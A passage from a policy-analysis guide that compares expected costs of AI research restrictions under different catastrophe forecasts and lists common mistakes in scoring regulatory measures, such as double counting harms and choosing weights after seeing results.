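| Thinks catastrophe likely | 50% | +$550 billion | +$445 billion |
| Is unsure | 5% | −$125 billion | +$26.5 billion |
| Thinks catastrophe remote | 1% | −$185 billion | −$10.7 billion |
| Most fears state power | 5% | −$225 billion | −$73.5 billion |

If the risk of abuse is ignored, the trigger is the best choice when the chance of catastrophe is between about 2% and 32%. Above that range, waiting for a trigger that misses 30% of real dangers does more harm than restricting research unnecessarily. Below it, false alarms do more harm than the trigger prevents.

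Readers who think catastrophe is likely should therefore support a restriction now, and may find even this one too weak because it would leave 70% of the loss. Those who think catastrophe is very unlikely should oppose both versions, but could still support reporting duties and better defences, which cost far less.

The reader who most fears state power might accept the trigger if the law had strong safeguards. If court review and an expiry date cut the chance of abuse from 10% to 2%, the trigger would have a net benefit of $6.5 billion on average. But if the same safeguards delayed the restriction so that it removed only 25% of the loss, the trigger would have a net cost of about $2 billion on average. This reader would therefore need safeguards that work quickly.

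Rules that make sense only under one forecast will lose support when the forecast changes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governance should not depend on a single prediction of progress to 2030. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney favours policies that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible". Reporting duties and tests of ways to verify computing use come close to meeting that standard.

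The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about timing. Some think it would clearly be good to start slowing AI aggressively now, while others expect this to be neutral or slightly good. All of them support piloting a moderate version immediately, so people can agree on a first step without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

A group that supports only measures everyone accepts may never adopt a strong one, which would be a serious mistake if the reader who fears catastrophe is right. Agreement on reporting duties is a reason to pass them soon, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict research.

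### Signs of a bad evaluation

Several mistakes can make a weak measure look good, or a good one look weak:

- The evaluator scores intentions. A bill's sponsors may say that it will prevent a catastrophe, but its effectiveness score should depend on which activities it would stop and how.
- The evaluator compares the measure with an ideal alternative. An international agreement might gain more time than a national cap, but that is a poor reason to reject the cap if no agreement is on offer. Supporters make the same mistake when they assume that a regulator will have perfect information and never be late.
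- One harm counts twice. Suppose a law's fixed costs force a small developer to close. An evaluator who takes two points off for cost, two for fairness and two for concentration has turned one closure into a six-point penalty. The closure belongs under concentration, and the other scores should fall only if the law does separate harm.
- The measure changes between tests. An evaluator might assume strict enforcement when judging effectiveness and light paperwork when judging cost. Nobody could pass the law that receives both scores.
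- Values influence the facts. The Government Analysis Function wants evidence or subject experts to determine how well an option performs, and decision-makers to say how much that performance matters. Someone who fears state power can give misuse a high weight, but that fear is no reason to lower the measure's effectiveness score.
- The evaluator chooses the weights after seeing who wins. Publishing the weights first makes this harder, as does showing how far they would have to change to reverse the result.
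- The evaluator reads too much into the total. A score of 31 doesn't make a measure 11% better than one with 28, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If two measures are within a few points of each other, the reasons for the scores are a better guide than the totals.
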